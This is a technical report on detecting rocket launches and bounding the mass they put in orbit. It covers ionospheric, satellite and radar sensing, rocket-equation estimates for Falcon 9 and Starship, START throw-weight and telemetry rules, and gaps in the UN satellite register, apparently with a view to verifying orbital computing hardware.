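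The method is sensitive enough to detect small rockets. Bowden and Brown (2023), in *Numerical Modelling and GNSS Observations of Ionospheric Depletions*, studied the March 2021 launch of a 13-tonne Electron rocket from New Zealand. They compared signals from three satellites, recorded by a receiver on the Chatham Islands, with those of the following day. On the line of sight that best matched their simulation, N fell by 2.7 × 10¹⁶ electrons per square meter, close to the predicted 2.6 × 10¹⁶. That changes the apparent distance to the satellite by about 44 cm at the main GPS frequency. They concluded that ground receivers could detect most launch vehicles, but they studied only one launch, on a quiet day, and knew when it had happened.

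Two more studies cover larger rockets. *Study on Ionospheric Depletion and Traveling Ionospheric Disturbances Induced by Rocket Launches* (2025) used 370 receivers across China and found that holes formed in the ionosphere within 10 to 15 minutes of all four launches it examined from Jiuquan, a spaceport in the Gobi Desert. The study identifies launch mass as the main influence on the holes' depth, but this is hard to establish from four rockets that all weighed between 216 and 249 tonnes. In *GNSS Remote Sensing of Man‐Made Space Weather Events on Consecutive Days*, Rajesh, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a Japanese H-IIA with China's Gravity-1, a solid-fuel rocket launched from a platform in the Yellow Sea. The two flights reduced the electron count by 50 to 70 percent.

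Those good results depend partly on geography. The Chinese study ignored satellites less than 15 degrees above the horizon, which limits each receiver to sampling the ionosphere within about 1,000 km. Land and islands have thousands of suitable receivers, but large parts of the southern oceans have none nearby. The holes also form mainly above 200 km, so a rocket that shut down its engines below that altitude would probably leave a fainter hole.

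No one appears to run a worldwide search for such holes, either. In 2000, *The use of GPS-arrays in detecting shock-acoustic waves generated during rocket launchings* proposed using GPS receivers in a global system to detect unauthorized launches and other events. More than two decades later, automatic analysis of launches from ionospheric data is still the subject of a French doctoral project, described in INSTN's *New tools for assessment of parameters of rocket launches in near-real-time*.

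### Weather satellites, radar and public warnings

Weather satellites carry infrared cameras, and their images are public, unlike those from missile-warning satellites. The American GOES satellites in geostationary orbit have imaged many launches. *Satellite signatures of a SpaceX rocket launch*, from CIMSS, a weather-satellite institute in Wisconsin, shows a Falcon 9 about 30 km up, after it had climbed through thick cloud. In August 2026, CIMSS published images of a Falcon Heavy taken one minute apart (CIMSS, 2026).

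GOES normally images its whole side of the Earth every ten minutes, and takes more frequent images only of small areas that the operators select. A Falcon 9's first stage burns for about two and a half minutes, so the camera often scans the launch site before or after the burn. Small rockets are even harder to detect. CIMSS's *How Small of a Rocket Signature can GOES “see”?* suggests that Firefly's rocket may be ten times fainter than a Falcon. Satellites in lower orbits can see a launch only if they happen to be passing over the area. CIRA's *Rocket Launch Seen From JPSS Day-Night Band* (2026) describes one that photographed a Falcon 9 launch at night in April 2026 while passing over the eastern United States. No one has published a detection rate for weather satellites, and the known cases are successes that someone chose to post.

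Radar can track a rocket through cloud and after its engines stop, but an ordinary radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, so it can pick up an object 200 km high only within about 1,600 km. Radar is more useful after the launch, because a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, and usually passes within range of several radars within a day or so. A state that hid the launch would therefore also have to hide the satellite for as long as it stayed in orbit.

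Public warnings are the easiest evidence to collect. Used rocket stages fall along the flight path, so most launching states tell pilots and ships in advance which areas to avoid. Amateur trackers use the coordinates to work out a rocket's direction and likely orbit. North Korea has warned Japan before several satellite launches, though it usually tests missiles without notice. A state hiding a launch would issue no warning, so the absence of a notice doesn't rule out a launch. But analysts would have reason to look more closely at a plume that matches no notice.

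### Launches missing from the record

The public launch record looks close to complete. *GCAT*, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's catalog of artificial objects in space (2020), ties each object to a single launch, with rare exceptions. *Satellite statistics*, on his website Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 7,390 attempts to reach orbit since the space age began, of which 6,987 succeeded. The busiest year was 2025, with 329 attempts.

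McDowell keeps a separate list of "uncataloged" launches, which never received an official international designation. The list had about 95 entries by September 2026, and most have known explanations. They include failed satellite launches, high-flying missile tests, takeoffs from the Moon, and nine Starship flights that deliberately stopped just short of a lasting orbit. McDowell marks only six entries as flights that were skipped even though they completed an orbit or may have done so. One was a Falcon 9 payload that circled the Earth twice in June 2026 after a public launch.

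Two of the six show what can go wrong. In January 1995 a Japanese rocket malfunctioned while carrying a German capsule called EXPRESS. Everyone knew about the launch, but nobody tracked the capsule's three orbits, and its owners believed it lost until it turned up in Ghana months later. In July 2021 China conducted an unannounced test of a weapon that flew most or all of the way around the world. The United States detected the launch, and the public learned of the test that October from press reports based on American intelligence.

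Failures have stayed secret for longer. The Soviet Union's N1 Moon rocket destroyed its launch pad in July 1969. An American reconnaissance satellite photographed the wrecked pad within weeks, but the Soviet government did not acknowledge the program until 1989. Cases like these show that governments often keep launches secret from the public, but much less often from rival governments. A launch count therefore can't rely on the public record alone, and at least one party needs to contribute intelligence data.

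There is no publicly known case of a satellite reaching orbit without any foreign government noticing the launch. This is limited evidence that it has never happened, since a perfectly hidden launch would not be publicly known. Tracking objects in orbit provides an independent check, because radar might later detect a satellite that doesn't match any known launch.

The US Space Force tracks many objects that it has not tied to a particular launch, according to *Analyst Objects*, a page of McDowell's catalog. In February 2022 it reported 17,600 of them, and just under 700 of these were tracked persistently in the public data. McDowell treats them as debris and has traced some to rocket stages that exploded in the 1970s. Others remain unassigned because too many launches could have produced them. The public US catalog contained several hundred unknown objects in February 2024, according to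 a count by She, Phelps and colleagues.

A small satellite could be hidden among orbital debris for a time. A large computer would be harder to hide because its solar panels and radiators would reflect far more radar energy than a typical fragment, and any thruster firings to hold its orbit would distinguish it from debris.

### Reaching orbit without a bright plume

The energy that orbit requires makes a quiet launch difficult. One kilogram moving at 7.8 km per second, about the speed of a satellite in a very low orbit, has a kinetic energy of

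½ × 1 × 7,800² ≈ 30.4 million joules,

or 30.4 megajoules, the energy of about 7 kg of TNT. Lifting the same kilogram to 300 km adds less than a tenth as much. A one-tonne satellite therefore needs at least 30 gigajoules from somewhere, even with a perfectly efficient launcher.

An air-launched rocket must still supply nearly all the energy needed to reach orbit. An aircraft has carried the American rocket Pegasus to about 12 km before dropping it, and LauncherOne reached orbit four times after release from a Boeing 747 before its owner, Virgin Orbit, went bankrupt in 2023. An air-launched rocket also lights its engine above most of the cloud and moist air that hide an ordinary rocket's first seconds, so a satellite should detect it sooner. Air launch does give an evader a choice of location, because an aircraft can take off from a normal runway and release the rocket far out to sea.

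Sea launch offers the same freedom for heavier rockets. The company Sea Launch flew 36 large Zenit rockets from a converted oil platform in the Pacific between 1999 and 2014. In 1998 a Russian submarine in the Barents Sea launched two small German satellites on a modified missile. These rockets produce a full plume, and warning systems already have to detect submarine-launched missiles, which can come from unexpected parts of the ocean.

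Guns could remove most of the plume, but none has come close to orbital speed with a useful load:

| Launcher | Speed supplied (km per second) | Energy per kilogram (megajoules) | Share of orbital kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrying Pegasus | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.1 percent |
| HARP, a US-Canadian 16-inch gun, 1966 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 7 percent |
| US Navy railgun, 2008 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 10 percent |
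| SHARP, a gas gun at Livermore, 1990s | 3.0 | 4.5 | 15 percent |

HARP sent a projectile 180 km up, and it fell straight back. Its designer, Gerald Bull, later worked on a much larger gun for Iraq, with a barrel about 150 meters long. British customs officers seized parts of the barrel in 1990, before anyone could assemble it. The Navy's railgun, which drove its projectiles with electric current, fired a 33-megajoule shot in 2010. That is enough energy to accelerate just over a kilogram to orbital speed. The Navy stopped developing the railgun in 2021. SpinLaunch, an American company, used a spinning arm to throw test projectiles several kilometers up in 2021 and 2022.

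Much smaller objects have gone faster. In October 1957 an American research rocket carried explosive charges above most of the atmosphere, where they fired metal pellets at more than Earth's escape velocity. But nobody can put a working computer in a pellet launched by an explosion.

Even an ideal gun could not put a satellite into orbit alone. An orbit passes back through the point where the last push ended, so a projectile last pushed at ground level would return to the ground unless a rocket motor pushed it again higher up. Without air resistance, a shot angled 20 degrees above the horizon would have to leave the barrel at about 6.2 km per second to reach an altitude of 500 km, and the motor would then have to add 2.3 km per second. For a one-tonne satellite, a motor burning for a little over three minutes would need only about an eighth of the thrust of a Scud missile, so its plume could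 be dimmer than that of any rocket now used to reach orbit.

The shot would be conspicuous nearby, but distant sensors might miss it. Including propellant, the projectile would weigh a little over two tonnes and carry as much energy as 10 tonnes of TNT, and it would glow like a meteor in the lower atmosphere. The public list of large meteors detected by US government sensors typically starts at the equivalent of about 100 tonnes of TNT, according to *The Role of Source Geometry and Atmospheric Propagation* (2026). *FRIPON* (2020) reports that infrasound stations identify only about a quarter of meteors above that size. Observers might have to detect such a gun by spotting its barrel, which could be a kilometer long, or the satellites it launched.

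### Combining the sensors

Several imperfect sensors can make a good one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose infrared satellites miss 1 percent of launches, ionospheric measurements miss 10 percent, and infrasound misses the 27 percent that Hupe and colleagues found. If the misses are independent, all three methods fail together in

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.27 = 0.00027

of launches, or one in 3,700. At the 2025 launch rate, that is one missed launch every 11 years.

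Some of the weaknesses are separate. Thick cloud delays infrared detection but hardly affects the ionosphere, and a headwind that weakens the sound does not affect the plume. But a small rocket gives every sensor a weak signal, and a launch from an empty stretch of ocean is far from seismometers, navigation receivers and most infrasound stations. Suppose one launch in 20 is this hard to detect, and the infrared, ionospheric and infrasound methods miss 10, 80 and 90 percent of those launches, respectively. All three would then miss at least one launch in 280, which is more than one a year, even though each method's average miss rate could be the same as before.

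A state trying to hide a launch would choose exactly those conditions, so the published detection rates say little about its chances.

An evader who relied on small rockets would have to escape detection many times. Putting 30 tonnes of hardware in orbit 300 kg at a time, with rockets like Electron, would take 100 launches. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of detection, the chance that all 100 escaped would be about one in 38,000. But extra launches would not make detection more likely if the evader had found a lasting blind spot, such as a region where a warning satellite has failed, because the same gap could hide every launch. Radar searches for unexplained objects are the best safeguard against such a blind spot, since they can find satellites whose launches nobody saw.

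## Estimating how much mass a rocket lifted

A sensor that detects a launch does not detect the payload, which stays inside a nose cone, or fairing, until the rocket is above most of the air. An observer can still put an upper limit on the payload's mass, because a rocket carries a fixed amount of propellant and a heavier payload gains less speed from it. Above a certain payload mass, called the rocket's lift capacity, the rocket would fall back to Earth before reaching orbit. Lift capacity depends on the orbit.

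### The rocket equation

A rocket gains speed by throwing exhaust backward. The rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, gives the gain:

Δv = v_e × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed gained, v_e is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, m₀ is the rocket's mass when the engine starts, m₁ is its mass when the engine stops, and ln is the natural logarithm. Engineers often quote exhaust speed as specific impulse, in seconds. Multiplying specific impulse by 9.81 meters per second squared gives v_e.

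Because of the logarithm, the ratio of starting mass to final mass grows exponentially with the speed gained. With exhaust at 3 km per second, a rocket that gains 3 km per second must start 2.7 times as heavy as it finishes. The ratio is 7.4 for a gain of 6 km per second and 20 for a gain of 9 km per second.

To find the speed a rocket needs, start with the speed of the orbit. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a paper on weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit, gives the approximation

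V ≈ 7.91 × (1 − h / 2r) km per second,

where h is the altitude and r the Earth's radius. At 200 km this comes to 7.8 km per second.

The engines must supply more than that, because gravity slows the rocket while it climbs. The loss is the sum over the flight of g sin γ, where g is the acceleration of gravity and γ the angle of the flight path above the horizontal. A rocket also wastes some thrust whenever its engines point away from its direction of travel, though *Why do launch trajectories end downwards* (2017) finds that this loss stays small on the best trajectory. With air resistance, the losses usually total 1.5 to 2 km per second. The Earth's rotation gives back about 0.4 km per second to a rocket flying east from Florida. If the losses are 1.8 km per second, the rocket needs

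7.8 + 1.8 − 0.4 = 9.2 km per second.

### Lift capacity of a Falcon 9

SpaceX's Falcon 9 is a good example because its masses are public. The first stage weighs 22.2 tonnes empty and holds 410.9 tonnes of propellant. The second stage weighs 4 tonnes empty and holds 107.5 tonnes, and the fairing weighs about 1.7 tonnes. The second stage's exhaust speed is 3.41 km per second. The first stage's exhaust speed rises from 2.77 km per second at sea level to 3.05 in a vacuum, so 2.94 is a fair average.

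Suppose the payload is 23.3 tonnes and SpaceX does not recover the first stage. The rocket weighs 569.6 tonnes at liftoff and 158.7 tonnes when the first stage runs dry. It then drops that stage and, in this simplified account, the fairing. The second stage starts at 134.8 tonnes and finishes at 27.3. The two stages supply

2.94 × ln(569.6 / 158.7) ≈ 3.76 km per second

3.41 × ln(134.8 / 27.3) ≈ 5.45 km per second

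for a total of 9.2. The calculated lift capacity is therefore 23.3 tonnes, within about 2 percent of the published 22.8.

The estimated capacity depends on the assumed losses. With losses of 2 km per second it falls to 21.6 tonnes, and with 1.5 km per second it rises to about 26 tonnes. An observer who wants a safe upper limit should assume the lowest plausible loss.

Dropping the first stage is essential. If the Falcon 9 kept both empty stages attached and burned all its propellant at the first stage's vacuum exhaust speed, the equation would leave about half a tonne for the payload. A formula that ignores the rocket's structure can therefore be badly wrong. *The Deflector Selector* (2018), a study of ways to deflect asteroids, models a single-stage launcher with 700 tonnes of propellant. At 9.2 km per second, its formula gives a payload of 84 tonnes, which includes the rocket itself. This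 simplification suits a spacecraft designed to ram an asteroid, but not an estimate of how much mass a launcher delivers.

### What an observer can measure

The type of rocket is the easiest thing to establish, from its plume, its launch pad or a photograph. But versions of a rocket with the same name can have very different capacities. The first Falcon 9 could put 10.4 tonnes in low orbit, less than half of what the current version can. Published capacities can also be too low. In 2014 the Falcon 9 then in service could lift about 30 percent more than SpaceX's price list indicated. The company listed less because it was reserving the difference for landing tests.

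An observer can check such figures against the rocket's size. A tube as wide as a Falcon 9 holds almost 11 cubic meters per meter of length, so the first stage's propellant fills about 35 meters of the 41-meter stage. Treating the whole stage as tank would overestimate the propellant by about 17 percent, which is a safe error because it would overstate how much the rocket could lift.

Thrust and burn time give another estimate. Thrust divided by exhaust speed is the rate at which an engine burns propellant. The Falcon 9's second stage produces 934 kilonewtons, so it burns about 274 kg per second. Over its published burn time of 397 seconds, it burns about 109 tonnes, close to the 107.5 tonnes its tanks hold.

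Acceleration is more informative still, because a rocket at constant thrust accelerates faster as it gets lighter, and the shape of the acceleration curve shows how fast its mass is falling. Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis*, a once-secret CIA article on Soviet missiles, explains how analysts used the curve to find an upper limit on payload. They extended it past engine shutdown to the moment when the mass would have reached zero and the acceleration would have become infinite. In the article's example, the second stage fires for 145 seconds and the extended curve reaches infinity 58 seconds after shutdown, so the mass left at shutdown is 58/145, or 40 percent, of the propellant burned. That remainder includes the payload, the empty stage and any unburned propellant.

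The method gives only a ratio until the analyst knows at least one actual mass or thrust. Brandwein describes some ways to find one. For example, liquid in a tank sloshes at a rate that depends on the tank's width and the missile's acceleration. All these methods relied on telemetry, the measurements a rocket radios to the ground.

An observer without telemetry must calculate acceleration from the rocket's changing position. If each infrared image fixes the position to within 250 meters, three images taken ten seconds apart give the acceleration with an error of about 6 meters per second squared. Fitting a smooth curve to 100 seconds of images could reduce the error to a few tenths. The engine may also throttle down, so acceleration alone doesn't determine the mass. A Falcon 9 second stage accelerating at 34 meters per second squared could have 27 tonnes left if its engine is at full thrust,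 or 10.5 tonnes if it is at its lowest setting.

Radar can then measure the orbit. A 550-km orbit needs about 0.2 km per second more delta-v than a 200-km one, which lowers the Falcon 9's calculated capacity by 1.7 tonnes. Many satellites raise their own orbits over weeks, and a rocket that releases them lower can carry more of them. The observer should therefore use the lowest orbit in which the rocket could have released the satellites, rather than their final orbit.

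Recovering the first stage makes a bigger difference. When the stage lands on a ship, the published capacity falls to about 17.5 or 18.5 tonnes, because the stage must save propellant for the return. The rocket equation implies a reserve of around 40 tonnes of propellant, a tenth of what the stage carries. An observer who believed a false report of a landing would set the limit about 5 tonnes too low. Landings are hard to fake, because the stage fires its engines on the way down and must then reappear at a port or launch site.

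The table shows how errors in these quantities affect the estimate for a Falcon 9.

| Quantity | Error | Change in estimated capacity (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust, with every mass scaled to match | 10 percent too high | +2.3 |
| Second stage's empty mass | 1 tonne too low | +1.0 |
| First stage's empty mass | 1 tonne too low | +0.1 |
| Second stage's exhaust speed | 1 percent too high | +0.5 |
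| Second stage's burn time | 10 seconds too long | +0.3 |
| Speed needed to reach orbit | 0.1 km per second too low | +0.9 |
| Propellant saved for landing | 40 tonnes overlooked | +5 |

A tonne of error in the second stage's mass affects the payload estimate about eight times as much as a tonne in the first, because the second stage goes to orbit with the payload. Wonus, in *The Case of the SS-6*, describes how American analysts in the Cold War got the weight, thrust and fuel wrong for the rocket that launched most early Soviet spacecraft, but still calculated its payload capacity correctly because they had good data on the second stage. Their mistakes came largely from assuming that Soviet engineers built rockets as Americans did. For instance, they assumed that two tanks were equally wide, which led them to the wrong fuel. The Soviet Union exposed the mistakes when it displayed the rocket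 at the Paris Air Show in 1967.

### Why the true load may be far lower

Lift capacity is a firm limit because an overloaded rocket does not reach orbit. Giving the payload its own engine for the last part of the climb would add little. A Falcon 9 that stopped 1 km per second short of orbital speed could carry about 34 tonnes, but the payload would then burn around 9 tonnes of propellant to reach orbit. That would leave 25 tonnes, including the extra engine and tanks, compared with 23.3 tonnes if the rocket did all the lifting.

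Capacity is a much poorer guide to what a rocket carried. In December 2021 a Falcon 9 launched NASA's IXPE, an X-ray telescope weighing about 330 kg. Reaching its orbit above the equator required a turn that used a lot of propellant, but the rocket could still have carried several times as much. Customers choose a launch for its date or destination and often leave capacity unused. Many satellites also fill the fairing before they reach the rocket's weight limit.

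Flight data can leave the upper limit on payload mass well above the true value. Suppose a Falcon 9 takes off with full tanks and a 10-tonne payload. It reaches orbital speed with 12 tonnes of propellant left, about 44 seconds before it would run out. To a distant observer, that flight looks the same as one with a 22-tonne payload and no spare propellant, since the two rockets have equal masses at every moment. The observer can therefore lower the limit only from 23.3 tonnes to 22. If the stage fires again after releasing its payload, the observer can use its acceleration to estimate roughly how much propellant it had kept. Otherwise the observer needs to know how much propellant the launch crew loaded.

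### Weighing a satellite after launch

Observers can also try to estimate the mass of the satellite itself. Unlike estimates of lift capacity, these should err on the low side, because observers subtract them from the total mass launched.

Thin air still slows satellites in low orbit. The deceleration is

a = ½ ρ v² C A / m,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the satellite's speed, C a drag coefficient of about 2, A the area facing forward and m the mass. Tracking the orbit's decay reveals only A/m, so a large heavy satellite and a small light one can decay equally fast. Observers can calibrate the air density with satellites of known mass, but A is harder. On a satellite as wide as SpaceX's planned AI1, turning the panels edge-on could change A many times over.

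American analysts once made a large error with a method of this kind. In *The SS-8 Controversy*, Brandwein describes how they disagreed for more than two years about the size of a new Soviet missile. In October 1961 an optical sensor recorded the missile's nose cone falling through the atmosphere. Air Force contractors combined that record with telemetry, calculated the drag and concluded that the nose cone weighed about 11 tonnes, enough for an enormous bomb. They had assumed that it was shaped like a cone with a rounded tip.

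Other analysts thought the missile's second-stage engine was far too weak for such a load. Its pressure fell to zero within 0.18 seconds of shutdown, as in small engines. Supporters of the large estimate answered that a different valve could shut down a big engine just as quickly. In early 1963 the official estimate gave both possibilities, a warhead of 1.6 tonnes or 7.9 tonnes. The Soviet Union settled the matter by parading the missile in November 1964. Its nose cone weighed between 1.4 and 1.8 tonnes, so the drag estimate had been six to eight times too high.

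An observer who knows how much thrust a satellite's thruster produces can calculate the satellite's mass from its acceleration, without knowing its shape. A thruster producing a tenth of a newton for a day would raise a one-tonne satellite in low orbit by about 16 km and a two-tonne satellite by about 8 km. But the operator can change the thrust, so the method works best for satellites built in large numbers with the same thruster, or where an agreement requires the owner to report the thruster settings.

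A satellite's size, measured from radar images or photographs taken by other satellites, gives only a broad range for its mass, because a box a few meters across might be mostly empty or packed with equipment and propellant tanks. Size can still reveal a false description, such as when a supposed 200-kg weather satellite is as big as a bus.

### How arms-control treaties counted throw-weight

Governments have already written rules for estimating what rockets can lift. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range missiles on land and on submarines. It counted each missile type's throw-weight, roughly the mass of warheads, decoys and releasing equipment that the missile could deliver. The treaty text posted by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor gives each side seven years to bring its total throw-weight down to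 3,600 tonnes or less.

The US State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* sets out the counting rules. For an existing missile type, the treaty used the greatest throw-weight shown in any flight test. That rule alone would have let a country test a new missile with a light load and declare a low figure. For new types, the figure therefore also had to be at least the calculated maximum the missile could carry 11,000 km, or 9,500 km if launched from a submarine. The country that built the missile calculated this maximum to the nearest 50 kg, but had to assume full tanks and no more than 1 or 2 percent of the propellant left unburned.

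To stop countries from dropping ballast just before the engines shut down, another rule counted anything released during the last 1,000 meters per second of acceleration as payload. According to the American government's explanation in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol*, a country could otherwise have tested its missiles with heavy dead weights and later replaced them with warheads. The rules still left a gap for the Soviet SS-N-23. Negotiators wrote one definition for that missile alone, but late in the talks the Soviet side declared that the definition did not apply to it. The United States let the exemption stand but reserved the right to object if a later missile used a similar design.

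Each side checked the other's figures with its own satellites, radars and listening posts. To make this easier, each country had to announce two test flights of every new missile type in advance. The US Department of Defense's list of measures for carrying out the treaty includes a separate agreement on procedures for weighing missiles or finding their weight by other means.

START also required the sides to share the telemetry that Cold War analysts had struggled to decipher. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a country had to hand over recordings within 65 days of a test flight, along with the information needed to extract acceleration and stage separation times. It also had to provide the missile's acceleration at least five times per second of flight, to better than 0.1 meters per second squared where possible. With data that precise, an analyst who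 knew the exact thrust could calculate the remaining mass of a fully loaded Falcon 9 at shutdown to within about 80 kg.

The protocol treated data on the missile's performance separately from data on its warheads. Neither country could encrypt data on how the stages worked, but on a few flights each could encrypt data from the front section after it had separated. An agreement on space launches could similarly require the launching state to publish the rocket's acceleration and propellant load but let it keep its satellites' data secret.

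Much of START's method would also work for space launchers. Negotiators could choose a standard orbit in place of a standard range and calculate each rocket's capacity assuming full tanks. They would need to update the figure whenever a company improved its rocket. START allowed an existing missile's throw-weight to grow by no more than 21 percent, but a launch company would be unlikely to accept such a cap on a commercial product.

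The method is harder to apply to launches than to missiles. START needed one figure for each missile type, because a missile in its silo might carry anything up to that figure. The same approach is safe for launches, but it counts every rocket as full. Estimating the real load requires data from every one of the hundreds of flights each year. SpaceX shows speed and altitude during its public webcasts, but it chooses what to show and ends coverage early on many secret missions.

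The exchange of telemetry also shrank when the limit on throw-weight disappeared. START expired in 2009, and New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, had no throw-weight limit and required telemetry from at most five launches a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* compares the two treaties' telemetry rules. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some observers worried about losing the fuller exchange. With both treaties expired, any country that wants launch telemetry today would have to negotiate for it again.

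### Starship's capacity and flight record

Starship makes all of this harder because it is so large. Its 13th test flight, in July 2026, carried the first Starlink V3 internet satellites on a suborbital path, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026). The 14th, on September 28, was the first to reach orbit, according to CBS News' *SpaceX launches Starship on giant rocket's first flight to orbit* (2026).

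Flight 15 lifted off from Texas on November 13 and released 26 of the satellites. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the upper stage, called the ship, for the first time when it returned the next day. The flight lasted 22.5 hours, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

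As of early December, SpaceX was aiming to launch Starship Flight 16 on December 16 at the earliest, only 33 days after Flight 15 (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). Flight 16 is to carry 26 more satellites and will be the fifth flight of the current version (林, 2026, *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*). SpaceX has caught both halves of the rocket, but never on the same flight.

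Starship's payload capacity depends on which stages SpaceX recovers. Forethought estimates 200 tonnes if it recovers neither, 180 if it recovers only the booster and 150 if it recovers both. Recovering the upper stage reduces the payload because its heat shield, flaps and landing propellant must also reach orbit, and each tonne of them displaces a tonne of payload. The 50-tonne difference between the highest and lowest estimates is more than twice what a Falcon 9 can carry. SpaceX has said that a later version of Starship will lift 200 tonnes.

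An observer should therefore assume 200 tonnes until the ship has landed, and 150 after that. The loads so far have probably been much lighter. If a V3 satellite weighs about two tonnes, Flight 15 carried 52 tonnes, and a count based on capacity would leave almost 100 tonnes unexplained from that flight alone. START's rule for existing missiles uses the greatest load shown in flight, so applying it to Starship would give the same 52 tonnes and badly understate what it might lift. The rule for new missiles uses calculated capacity and would be safer.

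The ship's own weight also makes acceleration less useful. Suppose a ship weighs 150 tonnes with its landing propellant and carries 50 tonnes of satellites. A 5 percent error in the total mass at shutdown is 10 tonnes, a fifth of the payload. For a Falcon 9 carrying 17.5 tonnes, a 5 percent error is only about 1.1 tonnes, or 6 percent of the payload.

Observers have a second chance to estimate a ship's mass when it returns. On Flight 15, the ship fired one engine to leave orbit after releasing its satellites. If that engine produced 2.5 meganewtons, it would accelerate a 200-tonne ship at 12.5 meters per second squared and a 150-tonne ship at 16.7. Comparing the acceleration during this burn with that during the last burn before the satellites' release would show roughly how much mass the ship had lost. But the burn may last only about ten seconds, the time between two images from the main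 American warning system, so an observer would probably need telemetry.

A ship that stays in orbit adds the mass of its own structure, probably more than 100 tonnes, which the published payload capacity doesn't include. Someone could install computers inside the ship and leave them there, without releasing a satellite for trackers to find. Observers would have to record each ship's launch and return, and count any ship that stayed up as hardware in orbit.

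### Tankers and transfers in orbit

SpaceX's plans for the Moon and Mars depend on refueling in orbit. One ship would go into low orbit with its tanks nearly empty, and others would bring it methane and oxygen. After Flight 13 in July, SpaceX had moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks within a single ship but had not tried a transfer between two ships, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). Accounts of the two flights since then mention no such attempt.

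A tanker with 150 tonnes of propellant needs the same thrust and burn time as a ship with 150 tonnes of computers. If ten tankers fill one ship, they carry 1,500 tonnes of propellant to orbit and no computing hardware. Counting all of that mass as possible hardware would make the limit on hidden computers very loose, but accepting the operator's word that it was propellant would let a dishonest operator disguise a cargo flight as a tanker flight.

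The rocket equation offers a partial check, because the refueled ship eventually has to burn what it received. A ship needs about 3.2 km per second to leave low orbit for the Moon. If it weighs 200 tonnes after the burn and its exhaust moves at 3.7 km per second, it must have used

200 × (e^(3.2 / 3.7) − 1) ≈ 275 tonnes.

Observers who saw the departure could safely subtract that much from the total, as long as they had not overestimated the ship's final mass. They could not easily verify how much propellant remained in the tanks or boiled away. Liquid methane and oxygen must stay extremely cold, so some loss is normal, and an operator could use it to explain extra tanker flights. Inspecting a tanker before launch would be more reliable, especially if its design left no room for other cargo.

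Refueling in orbit does not raise the limit on the total mass launched, since every tonne of propellant still leaves Earth on a rocket that observers can count. But the smaller payload limits for distant orbits no longer hold. A Falcon 9 can send only about 8 tonnes toward geostationary orbit, compared with 22.8 tonnes to low orbit, while a refueled Starship could take its entire low-orbit cargo to geostationary orbit. Observers should therefore count every launch at its low-orbit capacity, wherever the payload ends up.

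Moving cargo between spacecraft also leaves the total mass unchanged while making individual satellites harder to judge. A satellite that contained no computers at launch could receive some later from a visiting ship. McDowell's catalog starts a new entry in an object's history whenever it docks with or separates from another object, so the public record can show that two craft met, but not how much mass passed between them. To estimate that, observers would have to work out the mass of both craft before and after the meeting, for instance from how much each accelerates when its thrusters fire.

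## What is declared, what is not, and inspection before launch

Counting every rocket as full can greatly overstate how much mass is in orbit. Launch companies have better figures, because they have to know a payload's mass to program the flight. Observers could use those figures instead of lift capacity if states declared them and let others check them. States already declare some facts about what they launch, but mainly to identify who owns an object and so that no one mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack.

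### What states report to the United Nations

The main duty to declare satellites comes from the United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, which opened for signature in 1975 and took effect the following year. It covers everything launched into Earth orbit or beyond, with no exception for military satellites. Article IV requires the state that registers an object to report:

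- the launching state or states;
- a designator or registration number;
- the date and place of launch;
- the basic orbit, meaning the time per revolution, the tilt to the equator, and the highest and lowest altitudes;
- the object's general function.

The text never mentions mass, and it does not require a state to describe the object's size, power supply or equipment. A state could therefore register a satellite full of AI chips without mentioning the chips and still comply.

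"General function" is the only item that bears on computing, and states answer it vaguely. Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018), in *Critical issues related to registration of space objects*, found that no state had ever registered a satellite as having a military function; at most, a state had said that a satellite was for its defense ministry. The United States answers with one of five single-letter codes. Its filing for May and June 2025 (United Nations, *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects*, 2025) assigns code C, which covers practical uses "such as weather or communications", to SpaceX's and Amazon's internet satellites, a weather satellite and three secret military satellites. An orbital data center would probably get the same code.

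The UN does not check what states report about their satellites. In January 2013 North Korea reported a satellite it had launched six weeks earlier and said it was for surveying crops, forests and natural disasters. According to Jakhu and colleagues, the UN seems to have recorded this without inquiring further.

### Gaps and delays in the register

The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) keeps a register of objects launched into space. About 85 percent of all satellites and other spacecraft ever launched are in it, according to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*. The share used to be higher. Jakhu and colleagues found that by July 2017 states had registered 94.6 percent of the payloads launched up to the end of 2014. In 2023 UNOOSA counted 15,550 registered satellites out of almost 17,000, or about 92 percent.

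Registration delays probably explain most of the decline, because launches have grown faster than registrations. States registered a record 2,636 satellites in 2025, according to a summary on Gondola of UNOOSA's annual report. But BryceTech's *Smallsats by the Numbers 2026* (2026) counted 4,466 small satellites launched that year. If 4,500 satellites are launched each year and each takes nine months to appear in the register, nearly 3,400 are missing at any moment. That would account for most of the shortfall if about 25,000 satellites have been launched in all.

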